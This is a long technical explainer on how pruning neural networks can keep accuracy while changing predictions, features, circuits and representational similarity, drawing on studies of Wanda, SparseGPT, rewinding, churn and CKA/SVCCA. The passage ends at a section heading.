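# Pruned neural networks that keep their accuracy but change inside: the evidence, the explanations, and what they mean for interpreting trained models

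## What pruning does to a network, and what it can leave unchanged

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, from single numerical weights up to whole neurons, usually so that the network needs less memory and computation. People have pruned networks since the 1980s, and still do, because networks can often lose a surprising amount before their accuracy drops. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) recounts a well-known case from 2015, in which Han and colleagues cut the number of weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of nine, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 57.1%.

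Accuracy measures only how often a network's answers are right, so a pruned network may keep its accuracy and still compute its answers differently. This matters to interpretability researchers who have studied the original network to explain how it works. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out that developers often compress a language model after researchers have analysed the original. People then use a different network from the one the analysis describes.

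### Weights, neurons and what to remove

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The examples below use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still vary with the input. Transformers, the design behind most language models and many image models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text or image to another.

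The dense network is the original network with all its weights. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning removes, so a network at 70% sparsity keeps 30%. The mask is the list of which weights stay.

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, while structured pruning deletes them in groups, such as all the weights of one neuron or one attention head. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, explain that scattered zeros may not speed up a network on ordinary hardware until a large fraction of the weights is gone, while removing whole neurons makes it faster immediately. However, structured pruning loses more accuracy. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, note that existing methods could easily remove 90% of the individual weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, but that removing more than 50% in whole columns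 without losing accuracy was hard even with extensive retraining. Unstructured pruning also usually leaves every neuron in place with fewer connections, so an interpreter can study the same neuron before and after pruning, whereas structured pruning may remove that neuron entirely.

The simplest rule for choosing which weights to remove is magnitude pruning, which removes those with the smallest absolute value. Because this rule ignores the size of the inputs, it can remove a weight that affects the output more than one it keeps. Suppose a neuron computes y = 0.3x₁ + 1.0x₂, where x₁ typically has size 10 and x₂ typically has size 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3, which typically changes the output by 0.3 × 10 = 3, while removing the 1.0 would typically change it by only 1.0 × 1 = 1.

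Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used this argument to motivate Wanda, which would remove the 1.0. Wanda gives the weight from input j to neuron i the score

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where Xⱼ collects the values of input j over a small set of sample texts (128 sequences in their experiments). It then deletes the lowest-scoring share of weights within each neuron separately. Input sizes matter so much in large language models because a few of their activations run about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight on such an input does a lot of work.

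SparseGPT goes a step further and adjusts the weights that remain. For each layer, Frantar and Alistarh look for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

as small as possible. Here WX is the layer's original output on the sample texts, and the symbol ⊙ means that the mask sets the deleted weights to zero. An exact search is out of reach for large layers, so the method works through the weights in order and, after each deletion, corrects those it has not yet processed. In the example above, suppose that x₂ always equals x₁/10. One can then delete the 1.0 and raise the 0.3 to 0.4, and the output does not change at all. Wanda misses this option because it treats each input on its own. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores the correlations between inputs, and Gupte and colleagues treat all three rules as better or worse approximations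 of one quantity, the average squared change in a layer's output, which they name perturbation energy.

The table gives the mean accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured on seven tasks after removing half the weights, with no further training.

| Rule | Looks at sample inputs | Adjusts surviving weights | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA-2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | – | – | 59.99 | 67.08 |
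| Magnitude | no | no | 46.94 | 60.93 |
| SparseGPT | yes | yes | 54.94 | 67.28 |
| Wanda | yes | no | 54.21 | 67.03 |

These models date from 2023, but they show how much accuracy after pruning depends on the model, the method and the sparsity. Pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity barely lowered the larger model's accuracy, but it lowered the smaller one's by almost six points. Magnitude pruning did badly on both. Frantar and Alistarh tested OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. They found that magnitude pruning preserved its accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 50–60% with minor losses.

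### Three procedures under one name

Studies of "pruned networks" follow at least three different procedures, and much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from mixing these up.

Some researchers prune a network without retraining it, so any difference from the dense network comes from the pruning alone. Wanda and SparseGPT suit this use, since SparseGPT computes its corrections by solving a regression for each layer, without training the whole network. But accuracy may also fall. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of either the neurons or the attention heads from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and left the other weights as they were. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.54 to between 23.37 and 140.10, depending on what they removed and by which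 rule. Changes inside those models are therefore evidence about damage, not about how a network can change inside while performing as well as before.

Other researchers prune and then continue training the surviving weights from their final values, a step called recovery training. It can use the original labels, or it can train the pruned network to reproduce the dense network's outputs, which is called distillation. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes structured pruning followed by distillation for a Polish language model. Recovery training can be brief or as long as the original training, and its length affects how far the surviving weights can move.

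The remaining procedure, rewinding, returns the surviving weights to their values from an earlier point in training and retrains them from there. Renda and colleagues compare this with ordinary finetuning. Let the original training last T epochs (passes through the data), let W_g be the weights after epoch g, and let the retraining last t epochs. Ordinary finetuning starts from the masked W_T and keeps the small final step size of the original training. Weight rewinding starts from the masked W_(T−t) and repeats the original schedule of step sizes. Renda and colleagues also proposed a hybrid, learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the final weights but repeats the schedule.

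Both kinds of rewinding beat finetuning on the image and translation networks tested. With learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50 matched its original accuracy after eight rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights and retraining. This compressed the network 5.96-fold, leaving about 17% of its weights. Researchers also rewind to the start of training, or soon after it, to look for winning tickets, which are sparse subnetworks that can train to the dense network's accuracy on their own.

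When a pruning procedure includes further training, both the pruning and the training change the network, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. To separate them, researchers can compare the pruned network with a finetuned dense control, which is the dense network given the same recovery training without pruning.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) uses a control to separate the effect of pruning from that of the recovery training that follows it. DeiT-III, an image-classifying transformer, originally classified 83.7% of test images correctly. After it was pruned with Wanda to 70% sparsity and given two epochs of recovery training on labels, its accuracy was 80.4%. The control, which had the same training but kept all its weights, scored 81.6%. Recovery training alone therefore accounted for 2.1 points of the 3.3-point drop, and pruning for the other 1.2.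 At 50% sparsity, the pruned network scored 81.6%, the same as the control.

The control is just as important when measuring what happens inside the network. Zhang scored how well individual neurons in the last block separate one class of images from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The score was 0.853 in the dense network, 0.773 in the control, which was finetuned without pruning, and 0.791 in the 70%-sparse network. Finetuning therefore lowered the score, and pruning, if anything, raised it slightly. Without the control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would look like damage from pruning. The small gain is not a general rule, because in DeiT-B, an older model of the same family, finetuning also lowered the score but pruning lowered it further. When the pruned network recovers by distillation, the dense network can itself serve as the control, because training it to copy its own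 outputs would leave no errors to correct.

The same check can weaken claims that pruning improves a network. Von Rad and Seuffert pruned 60% of the weights of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and retrained it for 50 epochs. Its accuracy reached almost 72.3%, about two points above the original. An unpruned GoogLeNet trained for 50 extra epochs reached 72.1%.

A finetuned dense control is less useful when retraining is so long that it amounts to training anew, as it can be after rewinding. A dense network trained from a second seed is then a better comparison. Even without pruning, networks trained from different seeds can have distinct representations at comparable performance, as *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) notes. A difference between a pruned network and its parent therefore means little until one knows how large the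 difference between seeds is. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with image classifiers that they retrained after each round of pruning for as many epochs as the original training. Even after this full retraining, the pruned networks retained something of their parent. They agreed with its predictions clearly more often than a separately trained dense network did, although agreement fell with more pruning.

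### What interpreters look at

A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces in a layer. In a layer with 768 neurons, each input becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers can compare which inputs lie close together in two networks, even when no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed a score for this comparison, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and used it to find matching layers in networks trained from different seeds.

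A feature is a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input, such as "the text is in French". It need not line up with a single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons, so features have to share. Three features can fit into two neurons, for instance, if their directions point 120 degrees apart, at the price that each neuron responds to more than one of them. To separate such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations. It turns an activation pattern x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

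f(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The matrix W_enc measures how strongly each feature is present, σ is a function such as ReLU, the columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and the two b terms are constants. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt pattern and the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active at a time.

An SAE is specific to the network whose activations it was trained on, and a different training seed can produce different features even for the same network. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs that were trained on the same language model and differed only in seed. Under a strict matching rule, between 1.1% and 3.9% of the features in one SAE had a match in the other. So if a feature from the dense network has no match in the pruned network's SAE, pruning did not necessarily destroy it.

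A circuit is a small set of a network's components that is enough to produce one behaviour. Faumi and Sumanathilaka work with the best-known example, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2022. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress "John", and others copy "Mary" to the output.

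Evidence for a circuit comes mostly from ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero or its average and observing how the output changes. Activation patching is similar, but uses the component's activation on a different input as the replacement. Zhang instead ablates everything outside the candidate circuit. A circuit for "American alligator" is a small set of components that still reproduces the network's decisions about alligators when all other components are set to their average activations. In the dense DeiT-III, such circuits contained 15% of the components on average.

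Removing a neuron by structured pruning, with no further training, is the same as setting its output to zero in an ablation. The dense network's ablation results therefore predict the immediate effect of removing that neuron, but not how the other neurons will change once training resumes.

### Two units that do the same job

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how an interpretation can fail while the output stays perfect. Both units compute ReLU(x), and the output neuron gives them the weights 0.6 and 0.4:

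f(x) = 0.6 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(x) = ReLU(x)

For x = 5, the units contribute 3 and 2. Ablating the second unit reduces the output from 5 to 3, a 40% drop that also occurs for every other positive input. It is true that the second unit carries 40% of the signal in this network, and the ablation is good evidence for it.

Magnitude pruning and Wanda would both remove the second unit, because its outgoing weight is smaller and the two units always have the same activation. The output then becomes 0.6 ReLU(x), which is 40% too low. Recovery training has one weight w left to adjust, and the squared error, (w − 1)² ReLU(x)², is zero at w = 1.0. The pruned network now gives the same output as the dense one for every possible input, so no test of its outputs could tell the two apart. But the statement about the second unit is now false because that unit is gone, and "The first unit carries 60%" is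 false because the first unit now carries 100%.

A least-squares correction of the kind SparseGPT makes would also move the surviving weight to 1.0, without further training. In the finetuned dense control, the weights would stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because the dense network already has zero error, so the extra training alone does not explain the change. The task does not require the 60/40 split. Only the sum of the two weights affects the output, so a training run with a second seed might have ended at 0.2 and 0.8.

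Exact duplicate neurons are rare in real networks, but near-duplicates can also be pruned. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) removes one of two similar neurons and adjusts the remaining neuron's outgoing weight to compensate. The resulting error depends on the size of the removed neuron's outgoing weight and the difference between the two neurons' incoming weights. The GPT-2 circuit also has backup heads, which copy the name when the heads that normally do so fail.

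Pruning can also leave an interpretation intact. If the small network had a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero, removing that unit would change no other weight and no output, and everything the interpreter said about the first two units would still be true. The output can therefore stay the same whether or not pruning upsets the interpretation.

### Five senses of "the same network"

In the two-unit example, the pruned network is the same as the dense one by some comparisons and different by others.

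| Sense | What has to match | The two-unit network after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions | The outputs, input by input | Identical |
| Same geometry | Which inputs a layer places near or far from one another | Identical up to scale |
| Same region of the loss surface | The loss stays low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights | Yes for the outgoing weights: they sum to 1 all the way from (0.6, 0.4) to (1.0, 0) |
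| Same features | The directions that stand for properties of the input | Shifted: "size of x, if positive" once lay along both units equally and now lies along the first alone |
| Same circuit | The components that do the work, and their shares | Different: one unit in place of two |

The features row matters for anyone who reuses the dense network's SAE after pruning. An SAE direction that points equally along both units would register the property at only half its former strength, even though the pruned network still computes it in full.

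Pruning can also have the opposite effect in real networks, lowering accuracy while largely preserving the geometry of the representations. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared several image classifiers with their own pruned versions and found that CKA often stayed above 0.8 at 40% sparsity while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in the transformers. Two networks can therefore match in one sense without matching in another.

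## Equal accuracy does not mean equal predictions

Agreement between two networks is the share of test items on which they give the same answer, right or wrong, and churn is the share on which their answers differ. A flip is a disagreement in which one network is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose a dense network and its pruned version each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. They may get the same 800 right, or the pruned network may fail on 200 questions that the dense network answered correctly and succeed on the 200 that it missed. In the second case, 400 answers have changed between right and wrong while accuracy has stayed at 80%. No more than 400 can change in this way, because the dense network made only 200 errors for the pruned one to correct. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove that churn, the share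 of items on which two models' predictions differ, cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which may disagree on as few as 1% of items or as many as 19%.

These measures use only each network's top answer. Most classifiers and language models give a probability to every possible answer, so one can also measure the divergence between the dense network's probabilities p and the pruned network's probabilities q. Two common measures are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

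TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sums run over all possible answers v, and both measures are zero when the probabilities are identical. Here are two invented cases with only two possible answers:

| Dense network | Pruned network | Same top answer | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | no | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | yes | 0.39 | 0.46 |

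The answer changes only in the first case, even though the probabilities barely change there and change a lot in the second.

Over many items, however, total variation predicts the number of changed answers well. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 altered copies of 19 language models, including copies pruned by magnitude, with Wanda and with SparseGPT. Felicio measured how often the dense model and the altered copy differed in their most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) when given the same text. The share of tokens that differed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases, so a total variation of 0.05 means that about one token in 20 changes. KL divergence is harder to interpret because the number of changed tokens grows roughly with its square root, so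 halving the KL divergence removes only about 30% of the changes.

Divergence does not determine accuracy either. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that gave the same KL divergence on maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but accuracy fell by 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose by 4.8 points with Wanda. Accuracy depends on which tokens change, and neither KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens measures this.

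### The images on which pruned networks depart

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by Hooker, Courville and colleagues, is the best-known early study of how pruning changes predictions. They trained 30 dense networks and 30 pruned ones at each sparsity so that random variation between single training runs would not distort the comparison. For each test image, they compared the label that most of the dense networks predicted with the label that most of the pruned networks predicted. They called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE) if the two labels differed.

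They also looked for classes whose accuracy changed by more or less than the network's overall accuracy did. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. The networks in the last row keep all their weights but store them as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

| Networks | Accuracy (%) | PIEs | Classes with a significant relative change |
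|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row serves as a baseline because rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network. It still produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning to 30% sparsity did. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate population for each method, so most of these images probably reflect differences between training runs that a vote among 30 networks does not fully remove. Chance would also inflate the class counts, since about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance at their 5% significance level. The effect of pruning is therefore doubtful at 30% sparsity. At 50% it shows in the classes but hardly in the images, and it is clear in both at 70% and 90%, where overall accuracy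 had also slipped.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which. They judged that 43.6% of the PIEs required a choice between closely related classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59.2% of the PIEs, compared with 39.5% of the other images, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20.1%, compared with 8.9%. Blur and similar faults were no more common among PIEs. Dense networks also did badly on PIEs, with 39.8% accuracy on those from 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% on the whole test set. Some of the changed predictions therefore replace one defensible label with another, or one error with another.

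After pruning, the classes that lost accuracy relative to the average lost far more than the other classes gained. The accuracy gap between pruned and dense networks was also larger on unusual inputs. At 70% sparsity, pruned networks were 1.7 points less accurate than dense ones on clean images and 4.3 points less accurate on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels.

Hooker and colleagues pruned networks during training, starting from random weights, so no pruned network in their study came from a finished dense one. They compared populations of networks, but someone interpreting a model needs to know what happened to that particular network.

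### Why the damage is uneven

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the unevenness with a bound on how much loss a group of examples can gain. Let d be the distance between the weights before and after pruning. For group a, the increase in loss is at most

‖g_a‖ · d + ½ λ_a · d² + smaller terms

Here g_a is the gradient of the group's loss, which measures how steeply that loss changes as the weights move, and λ_a is the loss's largest curvature. Pruning moves the weights by the same distance d for every group, so loss can increase most for the groups whose losses are steep or sharply curved.

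Small groups tend to have steep losses. When training ends at a minimum, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, but those of a single group need not. If one group has 900 examples and the other has 100, the two groups' sums cancel, so the average gradient in the small group is nine times as long. The curvature depends partly on how close the examples lie to the decision boundary, where the network switches its answer. For a network that gives probability f to one of two classes, the bound on λ_a contains the factor f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and about 0.01 at f = 0.99.

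Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that classified photographs of faces by ethnic group. With pruning, accuracy held steady or rose for the group labelled White, which made up 42% of the data. The group labelled Others, which made up 7%, started with lower accuracy and steeper gradients, and its accuracy fell sharply. This fits the bound, but an upper bound only limits how much pruning can harm a group and doesn't show that the harm will occur.

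In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) gave a related explanation based on a simpler quantity, the dense network's uncertainty. They trained ResNet-18 to predict 40 attributes of celebrity photographs and counted a prediction as uncertain if its probability lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Uncertain predictions were far more common among images whose majority label changed between five dense and five pruned networks than in the test set as a whole. One can therefore identify many of the vulnerable images before pruning.

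Iofinova and colleagues also found that pruning does not have to harm minorities. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the dense networks to 91.3% at 95% sparsity, and bias increased little up to 90–95% sparsity. Bias here mainly means that a network exaggerates a correlation in the data, such as the one between being male and having a double chin. They attribute their better results to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Above 95% sparsity, bias grew even though accuracy hardly changed.

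These accounts are based on the dense network's outputs and gradients. Zhang looked for the cause inside the network, and reversed most of the damage to a class by restoring the weights that pruning had removed from that class's circuit.

### Flips in language models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question in large language models. As the researchers pruned Llama2-13b with Wanda, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, while the number of flips (answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right) rose steadily. Most of the paper's detailed figures are for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, but they help to explain why gains and losses nearly cancel.

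How easily an answer changes depends on the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance can change the answer only if the margin is narrow, and margins are narrower when the model is wrong. In the chat version of Llama2-13b, the average margin on MMLU was 0.72 for correct answers and 0.44 for incorrect ones. One 4-bit method accordingly changed 6.1% of the correct answers and 14.4% of the incorrect ones. On an exam of 1,000 four-option questions, of which the model gets 500 right, these rates would change about 30 correct answers and 72 incorrect ones. If the changed incorrect answers moved to the other three options at random, about 24 would become correct. Accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, although 54 answers would have switched between correct and incorrect.

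Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same cancellation across 1,707 published comparisons, which concern quantisation and not pruning. In 145 of them the compressed model had exactly the accuracy of its baseline, and in 128 of those 145 it still got different items right. Flips also make it harder to establish that accuracy has survived. If the true difference is zero and the share of flipped items is c, a test needs about

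n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · c / m²

items for an 80% chance of confirming that the two accuracies lie within a margin m. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. They scored within 0.58 points of each other but flipped on 17.66% of the problems, and confirming equality within two points would have taken 2,730.

The form of the test also seems to matter. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned language models that pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when no options are given. One model gave the date the Azores were discovered as "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards. The pruned model still chose the correct option in a multiple-choice test, and the first token of its old answer had fallen only to third among its candidates.

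Pruning appears to reduce accuracy more when the model's answers are long. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) took coding problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved in every attempt before pruning and split them into two halves by the length of its original responses. After pruning, accuracy fell more on the half with longer responses. A likely reason is that a longer response contains more tokens where a change can lead to a wrong solution.

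Margins are only part of the explanation. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that facts that survive random damage to a model also tend to survive compression. The median rank correlations were between 0.51 and 0.63 for three compression methods, after controlling for the intact model's margin and how common the answer was. Two facts that the intact model predicts with equal confidence can therefore differ in how well they survive damage, and the model's outputs before damage do not show this difference.

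### Dense networks disagree with each other too

This disagreement may not be specific to pruning, since two dense networks trained from different seeds also disagree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Its accuracy was about 91.7% each time, yet any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the images. Runs on graphics processors still disagreed on 3.7% when they started from the same weights and used the training data in the same order, because the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. Under the same conditions, runs on ordinary processors agreed on every image.

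The objection is a good reason not to treat every changed answer as damage from pruning. Hooker and colleagues partly answer it by using populations of 30 networks, though their 16-bit results show how much noise remains. Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruning an individual network and fully retraining it changed its answers less than training with a new seed did. This may not hold for winning tickets, which restart from early weights and may then train towards a different solution.

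The objection does not remove the problem for an interpreter, because an explanation of one dense network may not hold for another trained the same way from a different seed. If a pruned network differs from its parent as much as two such dense networks differ from each other, that is a reason to check the explanation again on the pruned network.

### From changed answers to changed computation

If a dense and a pruned network give different answers to the same input, they compute different functions, and no complete account of how the dense network handles that input can be true of both. But the different answers do not show where the computation changed. For example, if the earlier network of two identical units, with output 0.6 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(x), answers "yes" whenever the output exceeds 1, it answers "yes" for every x above 1. Removing the second unit without retraining raises that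 cutoff on x to 1.67. Keeping both units and raising the output threshold from 1 to 1.67 would give the same answers. An account of the two units in the dense network would still be correct after the threshold change, but not after the pruning.

Felicio's measurements show the same ambiguity in real models. Pruning, rounding the weights, removing whole layers and adding random noise alter a network in very different ways, but all changed about the same number of tokens for a given total variation. We therefore cannot tell from the number of changed tokens which of these alterations a model has undergone.

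## How far the geometry of activations moves

Researchers compare the activations of the dense and pruned networks layer by layer to find where the computation changed. They run the same inputs through both networks and record each layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Most studies compare the two tables using scores that ignore some rearrangements of the neurons, because retraining can move a property from one neuron to another or spread it over several. Comparing the tables column by column, the strictest test, would count that as a large change even if the layer still held the same information.

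### What the similarity scores ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons in one layer and the weighted sum of neurons in the other that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as neurons in the smaller layer. The average of these correlations is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Any invertible linear change to a layer's activations leaves the score unchanged, including reordering the neurons, rotating the activation space or scaling each neuron by its own factor.

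Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which a layer's activations vary least, because small variations are often noise. It usually keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many of the canonical correlations kept changing after a network's performance had settled, which suggests that performance did not depend on them. They proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the pairs of directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

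Linear CKA compares inputs instead of neurons. Let X be one layer's table of activations, with the mean of each column subtracted, and let K = XXᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and it is large when the two inputs produce similar patterns. Let L be the same table for the other network. CKA is then the cosine between the two:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

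Reordering the neurons, rotating the space or scaling the whole layer by one factor leaves CKA unchanged, but scaling a single neuron does not.

One can also compute CKA from the neurons. The numerator is then the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron of one network and each neuron of the other, and the two factors below it are the square roots of the same sum within each network. Suppose that a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 10 and 1, and that pruning deletes the second:

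CKA = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) · √10²) = 100 / (10.05 × 10) ≈ 0.995

The CKA score hardly drops, yet if the next layer relies only on the second unit, the network can no longer do its task. If both units had a variance of 1, the same deletion would lower CKA to 1/√2, or about 0.71. CKA depends on how much a unit varies, whether or not later layers use it.

The table gives the scores for this layer after several changes.

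| Change to the layer | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the units, rotate them or double both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply the second unit by √10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Delete the second unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Replace the second unit with an unrelated signal of the same variance | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The deletion does not change SVCCA, because SVCCA averages over only as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions. Replacing the second unit with an unrelated signal halves SVCCA but barely changes CKA, because SVCCA weights the two units equally and CKA gives the second very little weight.

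A layer can change in ways that matter for interpretation even when all three scores stay at 1. Suppose its units a and b become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. This is an orthogonal transformation, so the scores don't change. But a description of what unit a responds to would be false of the new first unit, and a feature direction saved from the old layer would point the wrong way in the new one.

### Pruned image classifiers in 2020

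In *Is Pruning Compression?*, Blakeney, Yan and Zong (2020) used SVCCA to test whether a pruned network keeps the representations of the original. They trained ResNet-34, VGG-16 and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They then removed the smallest weights in each layer, either in one pass or gradually, and retrained the networks.

The pruned ResNet-34 stayed fairly similar to the original at 30% sparsity and became less similar as sparsity rose. In both ResNet-34 and VGG-16, the earliest layers stayed highly similar to the originals. As ResNet-34 retrained at 90% sparsity, the layers nearest the output changed fastest and settled first.

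Blakeney and colleagues concluded that pruned networks develop substantially different representations at similar accuracy. The gradually pruned networks did have similar accuracy up to 80% sparsity.

| Network and data | Dense (%) | 60% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 91.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
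| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

At 90% sparsity, ResNet-34 lost eight points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. VGG-16 fell to chance on both datasets when it was pruned to 90% in a single pass. Its gain of more than six points on CIFAR-100 under gradual pruning suggests that the dense network had not finished learning, and Blakeney and colleagues note that gradual pruning involves far more training. They did not finetune a dense network as a control, so the extra training may account for some of the change in the representations.

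They also kept the masks of pruned ResNet-34 networks, reset all the weights to new random values and trained the networks again. The median similarity to the original was below 0.5 at every sparsity, about the same as with a random mask. The mask alone therefore preserved little of the original representation, and any greater similarity in the ordinary pruned networks must have come from the weights they inherited.

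Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers*, also used SVCCA to compare convolutional networks with their pruned versions. They trained the networks on five subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing difficulty, and after each round of pruning they rewound the surviving weights to their values from early in training. The pruned networks performed about as well as the originals and had similar final layers, but their intermediate layers differed markedly.

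In *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same researchers tested whether this pattern depended on the score. They trained a version of VGG16 and a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a smaller VGG on photographs of house numbers. They pruned each network in 20 rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time and retraining with learning-rate rewinding, until about 1.5% of the weights were left. On CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose above the dense network's and then remained comparable to it through the last round, but on the house numbers it tended to fall with each round.

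The SVCCA scores suggest that pruning replaced much of the representation in the middle of the network, whereas the CKA scores suggest that the representations changed rather little. In VGG16, SVCCA fell to just over 0.3 in the middle layers and recovered to more than 0.9 at the output, where it was highest, while CKA tended to fall towards the output. CKA never fell below 0.75 in any of the three networks. In the ResNet, SVCCA stayed above 0.40 and CKA hardly went below 0.90.

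One possible explanation, based on the two-unit layer, is that pruning and retraining preserve the directions with high variance and change many of those with low variance, which would make SVCCA fall much further than CKA. Ansuini and colleagues also treated each position in an image as a separate input for SVCCA but apparently not for CKA, which may account for some of the gap.

They also compared the output layers of VGG16. Each output neuron stands for a fixed class, so a score that ignores rotation overstates similarity there. The cosine similarity between the raw outputs, which is sensitive to both rotation and reordering, fell from about 0.97 after light pruning to 0.80 after heavy pruning, while SVCCA stayed above 0.9. Two networks can therefore have comparable accuracy and similar output layers by SVCCA but still give noticeably different scores to the classes.

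Differences between seeds are a useful baseline here too. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found that their later layers differed considerably, even though all had learned the task. Wider networks were much more similar to one another than narrow ones. An SVCCA score of 0.4 between a pruned network and its parent might therefore be typical of two narrow networks trained from different seeds, but low for two wide ones.

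### High similarity after accuracy has fallen

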